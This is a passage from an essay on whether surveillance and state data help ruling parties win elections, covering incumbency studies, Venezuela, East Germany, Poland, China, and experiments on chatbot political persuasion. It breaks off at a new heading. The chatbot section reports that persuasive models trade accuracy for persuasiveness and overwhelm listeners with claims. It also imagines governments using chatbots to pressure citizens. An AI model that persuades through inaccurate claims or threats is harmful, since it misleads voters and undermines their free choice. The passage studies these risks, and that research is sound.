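| Elections | Narrow loser in power six months after the term was due to end | Narrow winner in power at that point | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 47% | +10 |
| OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) | 35% | 54% | +19 |
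| Africa | 22% | 64% | +42 |
| Asia and Oceania | 46% | 29% | −17 |

In Asia and Oceania, parties that narrowly lost an election did better at the next one than parties that narrowly won. Latin America also has a negative gap, of 10 points, but it could easily be due to chance. Descamps and colleagues find that the incumbency advantage is smallest in countries with middling levels of democracy, where voters regularly remove governments and institutions are strong enough to make them leave.

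A data advantage could be worth more than 10 points on average, because the 10 points are the net effect of holding office. Office brings several advantages, including data, but governments also lose votes when voters blame them for recessions and scandals. If surveillance added 15 points and blame removed 15, the incumbency advantage would be zero even though surveillance had a large effect.

### Postponed and unfair elections

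Governments in Western Europe and North America also have a large advantage, 26 points, and they get most of it honestly. A narrow winner there is 21 points more likely than a narrow loser to win the next election, and nearly all those elections are free and fair. The method can't show whether this is because voters reward good government or because incumbents benefit from publicity and easier fundraising.

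In autocracies, by contrast, a party that narrowly wins is 14 percentage points less likely to win the next election than the party it beat, yet 20 points more likely to be in power after its term should have ended. These findings are compatible because the first covers only cases where a next election took place. Among the least democratic fifth of countries, the next election came on schedule after 56 per cent of elections, early after 26 per cent, and late or never after 17 per cent. Among the most democratic fifth, the figures were 74, 24 and 2 per cent.

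Descamps and colleagues then split the advantage by how the party came to be in power: without a new election, by winning a fair one, or by winning an unfair one. Their fairness judgements come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that collects expert ratings of each country. In autocracies, nearly all the advantage comes from the lack of a fair election.

A government can postpone a vote without surveillance files. It could use them to make a vote unfair, for instance by forcing a rival to withdraw, but elections can also be classed as "not free and fair" because of ballot stuffing or newspaper closures. Surveillance could therefore account for a good part of the African and autocratic figures or for almost none of them.

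The national incumbency advantage has generally fallen over recent decades, including from 2005 to 2023, when digital surveillance was spreading quickly. Descamps and colleagues conclude that democratic backsliding has not yet made incumbents more entrenched worldwide. The decline is decent evidence against a large general effect of surveillance, but there could still be a large effect in a dozen countries. In autocracies, and after unfair elections, the advantage was bigger after 1990 than before. Surveillance might be one reason, but many dictatorships also began holding multi-party elections around then, which changed the set of countries being compared.

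Przeworski told Gultasli, in the interview *Professor Przeworski*, that governments trying to entrench themselves do lose elections, and gave Poland and Hungary as recent examples.

Regression discontinuity is least reliable in the countries where surveillance is most worrying. The method assumes that luck decides close elections, so narrow winners should be no more likely than narrow losers to have been in power beforehand. Descamps and colleagues found that this is true for most groups of countries but not for autocracies or for elections that V-Dem rates as unfair, which suggests that some incumbents there turned narrow defeats into narrow victories. Dropping the unfair elections doesn't fully solve the problem, because experts may be more willing to call an election fair when the government has lost it. The main results still hold when Descamps and colleagues instead keep only elections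 where the previous one was fair.

Close elections are also an unusual sample. *Electoral Turnovers* (2024), by Marx, Pons and Rollet, covers 2,488 national elections. Democracies held 59 per cent of them, but 84 per cent of those decided by less than five points. A government that has jailed its strongest rival tends to win by thirty points, so its elections are rarely among the close ones.

Marx and colleagues used the same method to study what happens when voters remove a government. In parliamentary elections that decide who governs, narrowly losing first place raises the chance of a new governing party by only 38 percentage points, because the old one can sometimes stay on by forming another coalition. Over the next four years, countries where the incumbent narrowly lost did better than countries where it narrowly won on an index combining the economy, human development and democracy,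 and perceived corruption fell. Entrenchment therefore probably does practical harm, even to people who don't much mind who governs.

### Digital repression and the survival of autocracies

The estimates so far all combine every advantage of office. To look at surveillance more directly, researchers have compared dictatorships with high and low levels of digital repression, which includes online censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance. *The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) covers 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year. Between 2000 and 2017, 37 of them collapsed, and the survivors had significantly higher levels of digital repression on average.

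*Democracy by Mistake* (2020), which covers every transition to democracy since 1800, concludes that rulers' deliberate choice to share or give up power helps explain at most about a third of them. In most of the others, rulers who were trying to keep power made mistakes, such as calling an election and losing it. A ruler with better information about the opposition might make fewer of these mistakes, provided that fear hasn't distorted that information.

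Secure regimes may buy more surveillance than insecure ones, which would make surveillance look more effective than it is. Suppose there are 100 dictatorships, half of them rich, and that 20 per cent of the rich ones and 60 per cent of the poor ones fall, whether or not they use surveillance. If 40 of the 50 rich regimes and 10 of the 50 poor ones buy surveillance systems, 14 of the 50 buyers will fall, compared with 26 of the 50 that didn't buy. Surveillance would appear to cut the risk almost in half, even though it had no effect.

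Researchers can remove this error by comparing regimes of similar wealth, but it is much harder to match regimes on party discipline or army loyalty. The error can also run the other way. If the rulers most afraid of losing power buy the most surveillance, they may fall more often because they were already at greater risk, which would hide a real effect of surveillance.

There are also too few dictatorships to detect moderate effects reliably. If surveillance lowered the chance of collapse from 45 to 35 per cent, which would be an important effect, researchers would need about 370 regimes with surveillance and 370 without to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. Even before any adjustment for wealth or party strength, a study of 91 regimes will tend to miss moderate effects and exaggerate those it finds.

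Measurement may be the worst problem. The scores for digital repression come from V-Dem's experts, who can see an internet shutdown but not a phone tap, so a state that watches people quietly and well may score lower than a clumsy one. Experts may also assume that a dictatorship that has survived a crisis must have good surveillance, in which case the score partly reflects the outcome it is supposed to explain. Spending is no better as a measure, given Dragu and Gieczewski's result that budgets can rise while the capacity to repress falls. Neither measure shows whether the information reached the ruling party.

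Dictatorships can end in a coup, an uprising or a lost election, and surveillance may be much better at preventing some of these than others. Catching a dozen plotting officers is ordinary secret police work, but keeping a government in office after millions of people have decided to vote for someone else is a different task. A study that groups all these endings together can't show whether surveillance helps with that.

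## Natural experiments on states that identify their opponents

To avoid the problems of comparing whole dictatorships, several researchers have looked for natural experiments within a single country. In a natural experiment, an event or an official rule, rather than the researcher, exposes some people to surveillance but not other, similar people. If the reason for the difference is unrelated to how those people would otherwise have behaved, comparing the two groups works much like a randomised trial. The close elections that Descamps and colleagues compared are one example. In practice the reason is rarely completely unrelated, and how far to believe each study depends mostly on how nearly it meets this condition.

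### Venezuela's petition signers

Under Venezuela's 1999 constitution, voters can force a vote on removing an elected official if 20 per cent of the electorate sign a petition. Opponents of President Hugo Chávez organised three petitions between November 2002 and December 2003. The Supreme Court blocked the first, and the Electoral Council rejected the second because people had signed it before the midpoint of his term. The council supervised the third, which nearly 3.5 million people signed over four days. Chávez won the recall vote in August 2004 with 59 per cent.

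Signers had to give their name, identity-card number and fingerprint. Chávez warned on television in October 2003 that the name of anyone who signed against him would go down in history, and a billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not". Luis Tascón, a pro-Chávez legislator, published the signers' names on his website. According to Human Rights Watch's *Political Discrimination*, Chávez authorised Tascón in January 2004 to collect copies of the third petition's forms from the council and said he would use them to expose false signatures.

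Chávez's supporters then built Maisanta, a computer program covering all 12.4 million registered voters. Entering an identity-card number brought up the voter's name, birth date and address, whether they had signed the third petition, and whether they had taken part in the government's social programmes. The program therefore combined the electoral register with welfare records. Human Rights Watch dates it to the 2005 congressional campaign, while the economists who later studied it date it to spring 2004. Both describe widespread allegations that officials used it to identify opponents.

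Officials had been doing this with simpler lists. In May 2004, a group of employees at FOGADE, a government banking agency, graded more than 500 colleagues from 1 (hard-line Chávez supporter) to 6 ("radical political opposition") and noted who had signed. By August the agency had dismissed 80 people, all graded as opponents, according to former employees. A court later ordered it to reinstate several of them. Chávez told employers in April 2005 to "bury" Tascón's list, but Human Rights Watch knew of no convictions for misusing it.

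The signers' names were on the internet, so they did not strictly give the government a data advantage, but the welfare records did. The government's main advantage over the opposition was its control of the public sector, which provided about 17 per cent of jobs.

In *The Price of Political Opposition*, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011) matched the lists with Venezuela's national household survey. They compared people who had signed any of the petitions with people who had signed none, before and after the recall vote. Signers already earned more, so the study tested for a change in the gap between the groups, which had been steady since 1997. After the list spread, signers' earnings fell by 5 per cent relative to non-signers', and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

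In a working-paper version, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009) also separated the signers by petition. Tascón's website had listed the signers of every petition, but Maisanta listed only those of the third. People who had signed only the earlier petitions had no measurable loss of earnings, while signers of the third lost 8 or 9 per cent. All these people had asked for a vote on removing Chávez, and it is hard to think of a reason other than Maisanta why their earnings should diverge just then. Signers' employment in the public sector fell by about a tenth, and more of them ended up in informal work, which is usually worse paid and less secure.

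The study's main weakness is that people chose whether to sign. In the researchers' model, a voter signs if *T*, the strength of his dislike of Chávez, is greater than π*P*, where *P* is the punishment and π is the chance that Chávez stays in office to inflict it. If the people with the highest *T* were also those whose incomes were going to suffer under Chávez anyway, perhaps because his policies hurt their industries, the estimated punishment would include that loss too. But Hsieh and colleagues found no clear loss in 2005 and 2006 among well-educated people who had signed nothing, or among non-signers in the occupations and industries where signers were common, which makes this explanation unlikely.

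Some smaller doubts remain. In one calculation, signers of the third petition had already lost about 3 per cent in 2003 and 2004, before Maisanta spread widely, although Tascón's list was online by then and some dismissals date from spring 2004. The gap between signers and non-signers also includes any gains by non-signers, so it overstates what signers lost if, for example, a ministry gave a signer's job to a non-signer.

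These figures also leave out the people the threat frightened out of signing at all, who may matter most politically. The third petition nearly failed. The council threw out 375,000 signatures and told another 1.2 million people that they had to come back in May 2004 to confirm theirs. That left about 1.9 million valid signatures, against the 2.4 or 2.5 million required. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the 1.2 million therefore had to return for the petition to succeed. Slightly more than half did, although a list of names was already on the internet. If fear had kept another one in ten of them at home, the recall vote might never have happened.

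The punishment that Hsieh and colleagues measured came after Chávez had won that vote, so it can't explain his victory. It also didn't end open opposition, since opposition candidates were still running for president in 2024.

### East Germany's informers

In East Germany the Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, preferred covert methods. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 staff and 142,000 unofficial informers, who reported on their friends, neighbours and colleagues. Someone the Stasi suspected might fail to get a university place or a promotion and never learn why.

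*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares pairs of neighbouring East German counties on either side of a district border. The Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to secure their territory, and some recruited far more informers than others, while the central government set nearly every other policy. The counties in each pair therefore lived under the same laws but had different numbers of informers.

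A county might also have had more informers for reasons of its own, such as a restless local factory. To remove the influence of such reasons, the researchers predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district and used only the predicted part. This technique uses an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the amount of surveillance but should not otherwise affect people's behaviour.

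The data on behaviour come mainly from a survey that began following East Germans in June 1990, after the Berlin Wall fell. The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 people, with a standard deviation of 14. In counties with 14 more informers per 10,000 people, residents later trusted strangers less, took less interest in politics and earned €84 a month less. They were also 4.5 percentage points less likely to intend to vote, from a base of about 80 per cent.

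The loss of political interest appeared immediately after reunification and lasted more than ten years before it began to fade. Lichter and colleagues found an effect in official turnout figures for the 1990 elections and a smaller one by 2009. Most of the effects were also smaller among people born in 1974 or later, who spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

These results depend heavily on the method. In a plain comparison of all counties, places with more informers had slightly more trust in strangers, the opposite of the paper's result. Lichter and colleagues plausibly suspect that the Stasi sent more informers to places with more civic life and better economic prospects, which would hide the damage in such a comparison. They also checked records from the 1920s and 1930s and found that counties with more informers had not differed from their neighbours in turnout, extremist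 voting or unemployment before the Stasi existed.

The method can't separate the effect of informers from that of everything else a zealous district office did, although allowing for political arrests barely changed the estimates. It also measures behaviour after the surveillance had stopped. East Germany held its first free election in 1990, when the Stasi could no longer help the ruling party, so the lower turnout did not keep the party in office.

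### Secret police and strikes in Poland

Surveillance may also make people angry. Nandong's model allows for surveillance that encourages protest, and communist Poland seemed to provide an example. In the corrected version of *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2024) counted secret-police officers in the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia and compared the numbers with strikes by the independent trade union Solidarność between 1980 and 1986 and with sabotage between 1975 and 1979. They measured sabotage by how little people produced on the Saturdays when the government expected them to work "voluntarily". Places with more officers had more strikes and less sabotage.

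The police may have posted officers where they expected trouble, so Hager and Krakowski used Catholic priests as an instrumental variable. In the early years of the regime, the secret police persuaded or blackmailed some priests into spying, and these priests helped recruit other informers. The Church decided which priest went where, usually to replace one who had retired, so it was largely luck whether a town had a priest the police could corrupt. The estimates based on priests at first agreed with the simple comparison.

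The 2024 correction weakens the result for strikes. Hager and Krakowski had adjusted for differences between towns, such as wealth, when predicting the number of officers but not when estimating the officers' effect on resistance. Once they adjusted in both steps, the effect of an extra officer on strikes fell from 0.15 to 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. The effect on sabotage became slightly stronger. Hager and Krakowski point out that the corrected estimate uses only 216 municipalities, too few to detect a modest effect reliably, and that they have other evidence for the link with strikes.

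Some of that evidence is testimony from former dissidents, who mentioned anger more than any other emotion when they described surveillance. Surveillance also forced people to prove that they weren't informers. In 1977 Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice that was home to an opposition group, whose members suspected him of working for the regime. They let him into the group after he took part in a public hunger strike at their request. People can only react like this if they know that the police are watching, and Hager and Krakowski expect less backlash against digital surveillance, which is harder to notice and needs no informers.

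They attribute the lower sabotage to strike leaders, who they say kept members in line to give the police no excuse to intervene. The dates fit this badly, because the sabotage figures end in 1979 and Solidarność was founded in 1980. Fear of the police looks like a simpler explanation, although the dissidents they interviewed did not mention it. The finding that has survived the correction is therefore the one most consistent with the common view that surveillance makes people more obedient.

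### Facial recognition in China

Chinese police forces can buy from software companies some of the ability that Polish officers had to gain by living among the people they watched. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined 9,267 news-based records of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with a database of government contracts to test whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, and whether the technology then reduces unrest.

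They compared prefectures, the administrative level below the province, from one quarter to the next. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

Economic trouble could cause both unrest and spending, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather as an instrumental variable. On a day when people were protesting somewhere in China, thunder or heavy rain in a prefecture affected whether people there joined in. Unrest predicted from the weather also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38. That larger figure deserves some caution because the statistical procedure involves a random step and the published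 estimate comes from a single random starting point. Across 100 starting points, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the estimate that didn't use the weather.

"AI-tocracy", a study of Chinese prefectures, tests whether police facial recognition reduces unrest. Weather that usually leads to unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures whose police had already acquired more of the technology. Similar systems bought by public hospitals, banks and schools made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems reduced the unrest, rather than the wealth or sophistication of the place. Police forces that bought more also hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

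The study's weak point is its measure of unrest. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands or threats, such as a call for a policy change or a threat to boycott. The records come from news reports, so police who frightened local reporters would appear to have reduced unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors generally tolerate reports of local unrest, and that the study's counts are similar to those of Radio Free Asia, which the Chinese state doesn't control. They don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on artificial intelligence.

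The Chinese Communist Party does not face elections it could lose, so fewer protests there do not win it votes. The finding matters more for what happens after an election, because losers who expect little from a revolt are more likely to accept an unfair outcome.

### Doubts about the ballot and pressure at work

A citizen who signs no petitions and attends no meetings can still vote against the government if she trusts that the ballot is secret. Even in an old democracy like the United States, many people don't. *Is There a Secret Ballot?* (2012) reports a nationally representative survey in which 25 per cent of respondents did not believe that their choices stayed secret. Social pressures appeared to influence their votes more than those of other respondents. More than 70 per cent of respondents also told other people how they voted, so a neighbour or employer could often find out without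 any surveillance.

Gerber, Huber and colleagues, in *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?*, tested the same doubts in a controlled experiment. Before the 2010 US general election, they sent registered voters letters explaining how the law and election officials keep ballots secret. Turnout rose among people with no record of voting, who were also especially likely to doubt that the ballot was secret. The letters did not appear to affect people who had voted before. Some citizens therefore stay at home because of a belief that a letter can correct, and a government that wanted low turnout could benefit by not correcting it. The experiment did not measure which party people chose.

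Employers can also take advantage of doubts about ballot secrecy. In *Political Machines at Work* (2014), Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi surveyed Russian employers and workers around the 2011 parliamentary election. Just under a quarter of employers had tried to mobilise their staff politically, and firms that depended on the state were among the most likely to do so. Some of these employers may only have reminded staff to vote, while some employers who threatened workers probably didn't admit it. A manager can put pressure on workers without an intelligence file if they depend on the job and suspect that he will find out how they voted.

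### How much this could be worth in votes

The table sets out what the researchers measured, and whether the government could have lost an election at the time.

| Country | Could the government lose an election? | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | Yes | Signers' jobs and earnings after the recall vote |
| East Germany | No | Trust, political interest, intention to vote and income after the regime fell |
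| Poland | No | Strikes, and output on working Saturdays |
| China | No | Police purchases and reported unrest |
| United States | Yes | Belief in ballot secrecy, and turnout |
| Russia | Hardly | Employers' attempts to mobilise staff |

The evidence for punishment and fear is fairly good, but none of these researchers estimated how many votes a ruling party gained. The East German figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that surveillance as intense as the Stasi's reduced turnout by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 80 per cent, in a country with two evenly matched parties. If both parties lost the same number of voters, the ruling party would gain nothing. If everyone who stopped voting was an opposition supporter, it would gain a lead of about 6 points. By the earlier survival arithmetic, that would raise its chance of winning one election from 50 to about 88 per cent. The ruling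 party's gain therefore depends almost entirely on which side's supporters stop voting, and the East German survey results can't show that.

Punishing opponents can also reduce a ruling party's support. Hsieh and colleagues estimate that Venezuela lost about 3 per cent of its output because signers ended up in jobs that suited them less well. The figure is very approximate because it assumes that employers lost as much as workers did from each bad match. But voters often blame governments for a weak economy, and a loss close to that size could offset some of what the ruling party gained from fear.

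Venezuela offers the best chance to measure the effect on voting directly. Nobody can see how a signer voted, but officials record who turns out, and Maisanta showed whether a person had abstained in earlier elections. Researchers with the later turnout records could compare signers of the third petition with people who had signed only the earlier ones, before and after 2004. If turnout fell only among those whose names were in the program, the punishment probably kept opponents from voting. If their turnout held up, the government had made its opponents poorer without keeping them from voting.

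## Experiments on campaign data and personalised persuasion

Maisanta let Venezuelan officials identify their opponents. Campaigns want similar information for milder purposes, such as deciding whose door to knock on. Its value for these purposes is much easier to test, because campaigns and researchers can choose at random whom to contact.

### What campaigns know about voters

Hersh (2015), in *Hacking the Electorate*, argues that most of what American campaigns know about voters comes from a core set of public records. States collect different records, so a party knows more about voters in some states than in others. In a passage quoted in Mark Pack's review of the book, Hersh adds that even the most sophisticated campaigns often misjudge what voters want.

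*Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) is an insider's account, as Nickerson directed experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign. American campaigns start from the official voter file, which shows whether people voted in past elections but not for whom. Analysts add census figures and past results from each voter's precinct, then calculate three kinds of score for everyone in the file.

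A behaviour score is the estimated chance that someone will do a particular thing, such as vote or donate. A support score runs from 0 to 100, and about 70 of every 100 people with a score of 70 should prefer the candidate. A score of 50 may belong to an undecided voter or to a committed one whose preference the model can't predict. A responsiveness score predicts how much contact from the campaign would change a person's mind or behaviour. To build it, the campaign contacts a random sample, measures which types of people change most, and looks for the same types in the rest of the voter file.

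Nickerson and Rogers think people overrate the data campaigns buy. Information on car purchases and magazine subscriptions is expensive and covers few voters, and most of it adds nothing once analysts know how a person has behaved before. The most useful purchase is usually an up-to-date phone number. This is a reason to doubt that tax or health records would transform a ruling party's campaign, since they too would have to improve on predictions based on past behaviour.

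State records could help more with identifying a campaign's opponents. Donors and volunteers reveal themselves only to their own side, so a campaign can identify its supporters much better than its opponents. Its database typically holds two or three times as many people with the very highest support scores as with the very lowest. A list of people who signed a petition against the president would fill much of that gap.

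According to Hersh, congressional offices have widely adopted these databases to handle constituents' requests for help, and often link their personal information to the targeting records that campaigns use.

### How many votes a good score is worth

Nickerson and Rogers consider a hypothetical campaign in a state the size of Florida, with 8.5 million voters. Contact from the campaign raises support by 2 percentage points on average. Support rises by 6 points among the most responsive fifth of voters, 4 points among the next fifth and 2 points among the middle fifth. It doesn't change among the fourth fifth, and it falls by 2 points among the last fifth, who are annoyed by the contact. A campaign that can afford to contact only a fifth of the voters gains 34,000 votes if it picks them at random and 102,000 if it picks the most responsive.

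The extra 68,000 votes are 0.8 per cent of the electorate. If all of them came from the rival, they would add 1.6 points to the lead and, by the earlier survival calculation, raise an evenly matched party's chance of winning from 50 to about 63 per cent. That would be a large gain, but the example overstates the likely effect in two ways.

A score only multiplies the effect a campaign already has, and Nickerson and Rogers describe an effect of 2 points as being at the high end. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and concluded that campaign contact has minimal persuasive effects in general elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) cites their review for its estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. If the average contact moved people by 0.2 points, the same excellent score would add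 only 0.16 points to the lead.

The example also compares a campaign that has scores with one that has none, but a ruling party's main rival usually has its own voter file. Suppose state records improved the ruling party's scores, so that the fifth of voters it ranked highest moved four times as much as the average voter, compared with three times for the rival's top fifth. Even with the 2-point effect, the records would then add 34,000 votes to the ruling party's total and at most 0.8 points to its lead.

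Nobody has measured how much big data adds to a campaign, and when The Intercept (2015) asked Nickerson whether anyone could, he replied that "the answer is 'no.'" Obama led Mitt Romney for almost the whole 2012 race, so his victory is poor evidence for the power of his data team. Baldwin-Philippi (2019), in *Data campaigning*, found scholars much more divided about the value of data than journalists and campaign staff, who tended to treat it as the key to winning.

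### Conversations with chatbots

In the older field experiments, long conversations with canvassers worked better than other kinds of contact and could change people's attitudes durably, but a campaign needs a great many canvassers to reach millions of voters this way. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, remove that limit.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments so far, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which had been told to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and those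 with the better models moved opinion by roughly 10 points. A 200-word written message from the same models moved it by about 7.

Because the researchers varied one thing at a time, they could show where the persuasion came from.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
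| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.4 |

The most persuasive models packed in the most checkable claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

On the same day, Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* on real elections rather than opinions about policies. In the United States, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai put the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale of preference between the candidates, about a third of which remained a month later. According to The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), opposition supporters in Canada and Poland shifted by up to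 10 points, and about one in ten respondents there switched their stated vote. The American effect was probably smaller because most voters already had firm views about Trump.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether chatbots are more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with videos, including real campaign advertisements, in two experiments with 10,417 people, and found them about equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models, which outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

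Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared the models with human persuaders. Over 18,978 text conversations, random members of the public shifted opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and the models by about 13. Debaters who spent eight hours practising against the model that had beaten them improved slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

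The researchers then made the model write as slowly and briefly as the coached debaters, and its advantage over them disappeared. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 when limited this way. Listeners were very bad at telling true claims from false ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. The model seems to have persuaded people more by overwhelming them with material than by reading their character.

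Most of the persuasive effect wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A party that talks to voters in spring would therefore keep little of the effect by an autumn election.

### What personal data adds

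The 0.4-point gain from personalisation in the table is the most relevant figure for a data advantage, because a challenger can rent a chatbot but can't get the government's files. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using personal data in their 2025 experiments. They put the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it into the model's instructions. They trained models on past conversations labelled with that information and nine further facts, such as age, ideology and party, and they used all of it to choose between possible replies. The average gain was 0.43 points, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method gained more than one point in any experiment.

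Other studies have mostly found similar results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages tailored to readers' political and demographic attributes, but these were no more persuasive than the best untargeted message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring.

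The best-known evidence for personalised persuasion comes from Salvi and colleagues, whose *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports debates in which the model sometimes received personal information about its opponent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) quotes their figure of an 81.2 per cent increase in the odds of persuasion, enough to raise an even chance to 64 per cent, and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, but no such consensus exists. The figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, as *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes, so it also includes any advantage the model had without the personal information.

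Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, matched advertisements to readers' personalities and estimated that this would win over about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. They based this estimate on readers' ratings of how persuasive the advertisements were. Chen and colleagues warn that such ratings rarely correlate with real changes of opinion, so a campaign can't safely count them as votes. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that matched advertisements kept their advantage even when readers saw a pop-up warning, so if the gain is real, labelling won't remove it.

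In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A government with accurate records would make fewer such mistakes than a party guessing from a voter file.

### An estimate of the votes gained

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a conversation immediately raised support for a policy by about 13 points, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later. They also advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9 per cent) made at least two statements to the chatbot.

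*r* is the share of voters who have the conversation, and *e* is the effect that remains on election day, in points. Each voter who switches sides changes the lead by two votes, so the lead grows by 2 × *r* × *e*. The table sets *e* at 5 points, which is generous because it assumes that everyone who changed their mind about a policy also changed their vote. The last column assumes that the 0.43 points from personal data fade at the same rate, leaving 0.17.

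| Voters who have the conversation | Only the ruling party has a chatbot | Both have one, with equal data | Both have one, but only the ruling party has personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.09 | 0 | less than 0.01 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 0 | 0.17 |

By the same survival calculation, a ruling party otherwise level with its rival has an 84 per cent chance of winning if it gains 5 points. The 0.17 points from personal data raise its chance from 50 to 51 per cent. If government files were ten times as useful as the data in the experiments, they would add 1.7 points at the highest reach and raise its chance to 63 per cent.

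If we instead use the American result on candidates, where a third of the 2.5-point effect remained, the one-sided gains are about six times smaller. Even on the generous figures, a government ten points behind would draw level only if it held this conversation with every voter in the final month and its rival held none.

Reach and timing matter more than data. If both parties have equally good chatbots but the ruling party's reaches half the voters and the rival's a tenth, the ruling party gains 4 points. A conversation on the eve of the vote would keep its full 13-point effect, so reaching a tenth of voters in the last few days would add 2.6 points to the lead.

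### How a government differs from an experimenter

A government could do better than these figures because it doesn't need to advertise for listeners. It could put a chatbot in the app that people use to claim benefits or file their taxes, where they have little choice about using it. The chatbot could also talk to the same people for years. Chen and colleagues tested single conversations but expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them.

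The column in which both parties have a chatbot also applies only if the rival can get one as good. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models will argue for. A government with influence over those companies could leave its rival with a worse tool, which would be a much larger advantage than any data file.

Richer data is a weaker reason to expect more persuasion. None of these experiments gave a model tax returns, medical histories or intercepted messages, so nobody knows what they would add. But participants in the 2025 experiments told the model what they thought about the issue and why, which is probably more useful in an argument than knowing their income. The experiments did not test using data to choose whom to talk to. Nickerson and Rogers expect scores to help with that choice, and a state with a good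 list of waverers could avoid many wasted conversations.

However, these experiments may overstate how persuasive AI would be in a real campaign. Participants were paid for their attention, and those in the 2026 experiments typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation. People in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and had agreed to listen. Nobody argued the other side, as rivals, relatives and newspapers would in a campaign.

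Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in their survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14 per cent, with a range of 1 to 60 per cent. Applying the median to chatbots would cut the one-sided gain at the highest reach from 5 points to 0.7. Chen and colleagues' cost estimates, $48 to $74 per vote for chatbots and $100 for advertisements, assume that all of the chatbots' effect would survive but only 1 per cent of the advertisements'. If 14 per cent of the advertisements' effect survived, they would cost about $7 per vote.

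Voters might also distrust a chatbot that they knew belonged to the government. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. A ruling party could avoid this by hiding its role, but it would risk a scandal if somebody found out.

Personal data might have its largest effect when used to threaten people, for example by having a chatbot mention their unpaid tax, but the persuasion experiments do not measure how many people would give in.

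## What archives and official inquiries revealed in the United States, Peru, Mexico and Taiwan

Most of what researchers know about blackmailing politicians or bugging a rival's campaign comes from files that a government expected to keep secret. Four countries have since opened enough of these files for researchers to compare them. In the United States, ruling parties regularly lost elections throughout the period. Peru's government collapsed in 2000, and in Mexico and Taiwan, parties that had ruled for half a century or more lost the presidency the same year.

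### What six American presidents received

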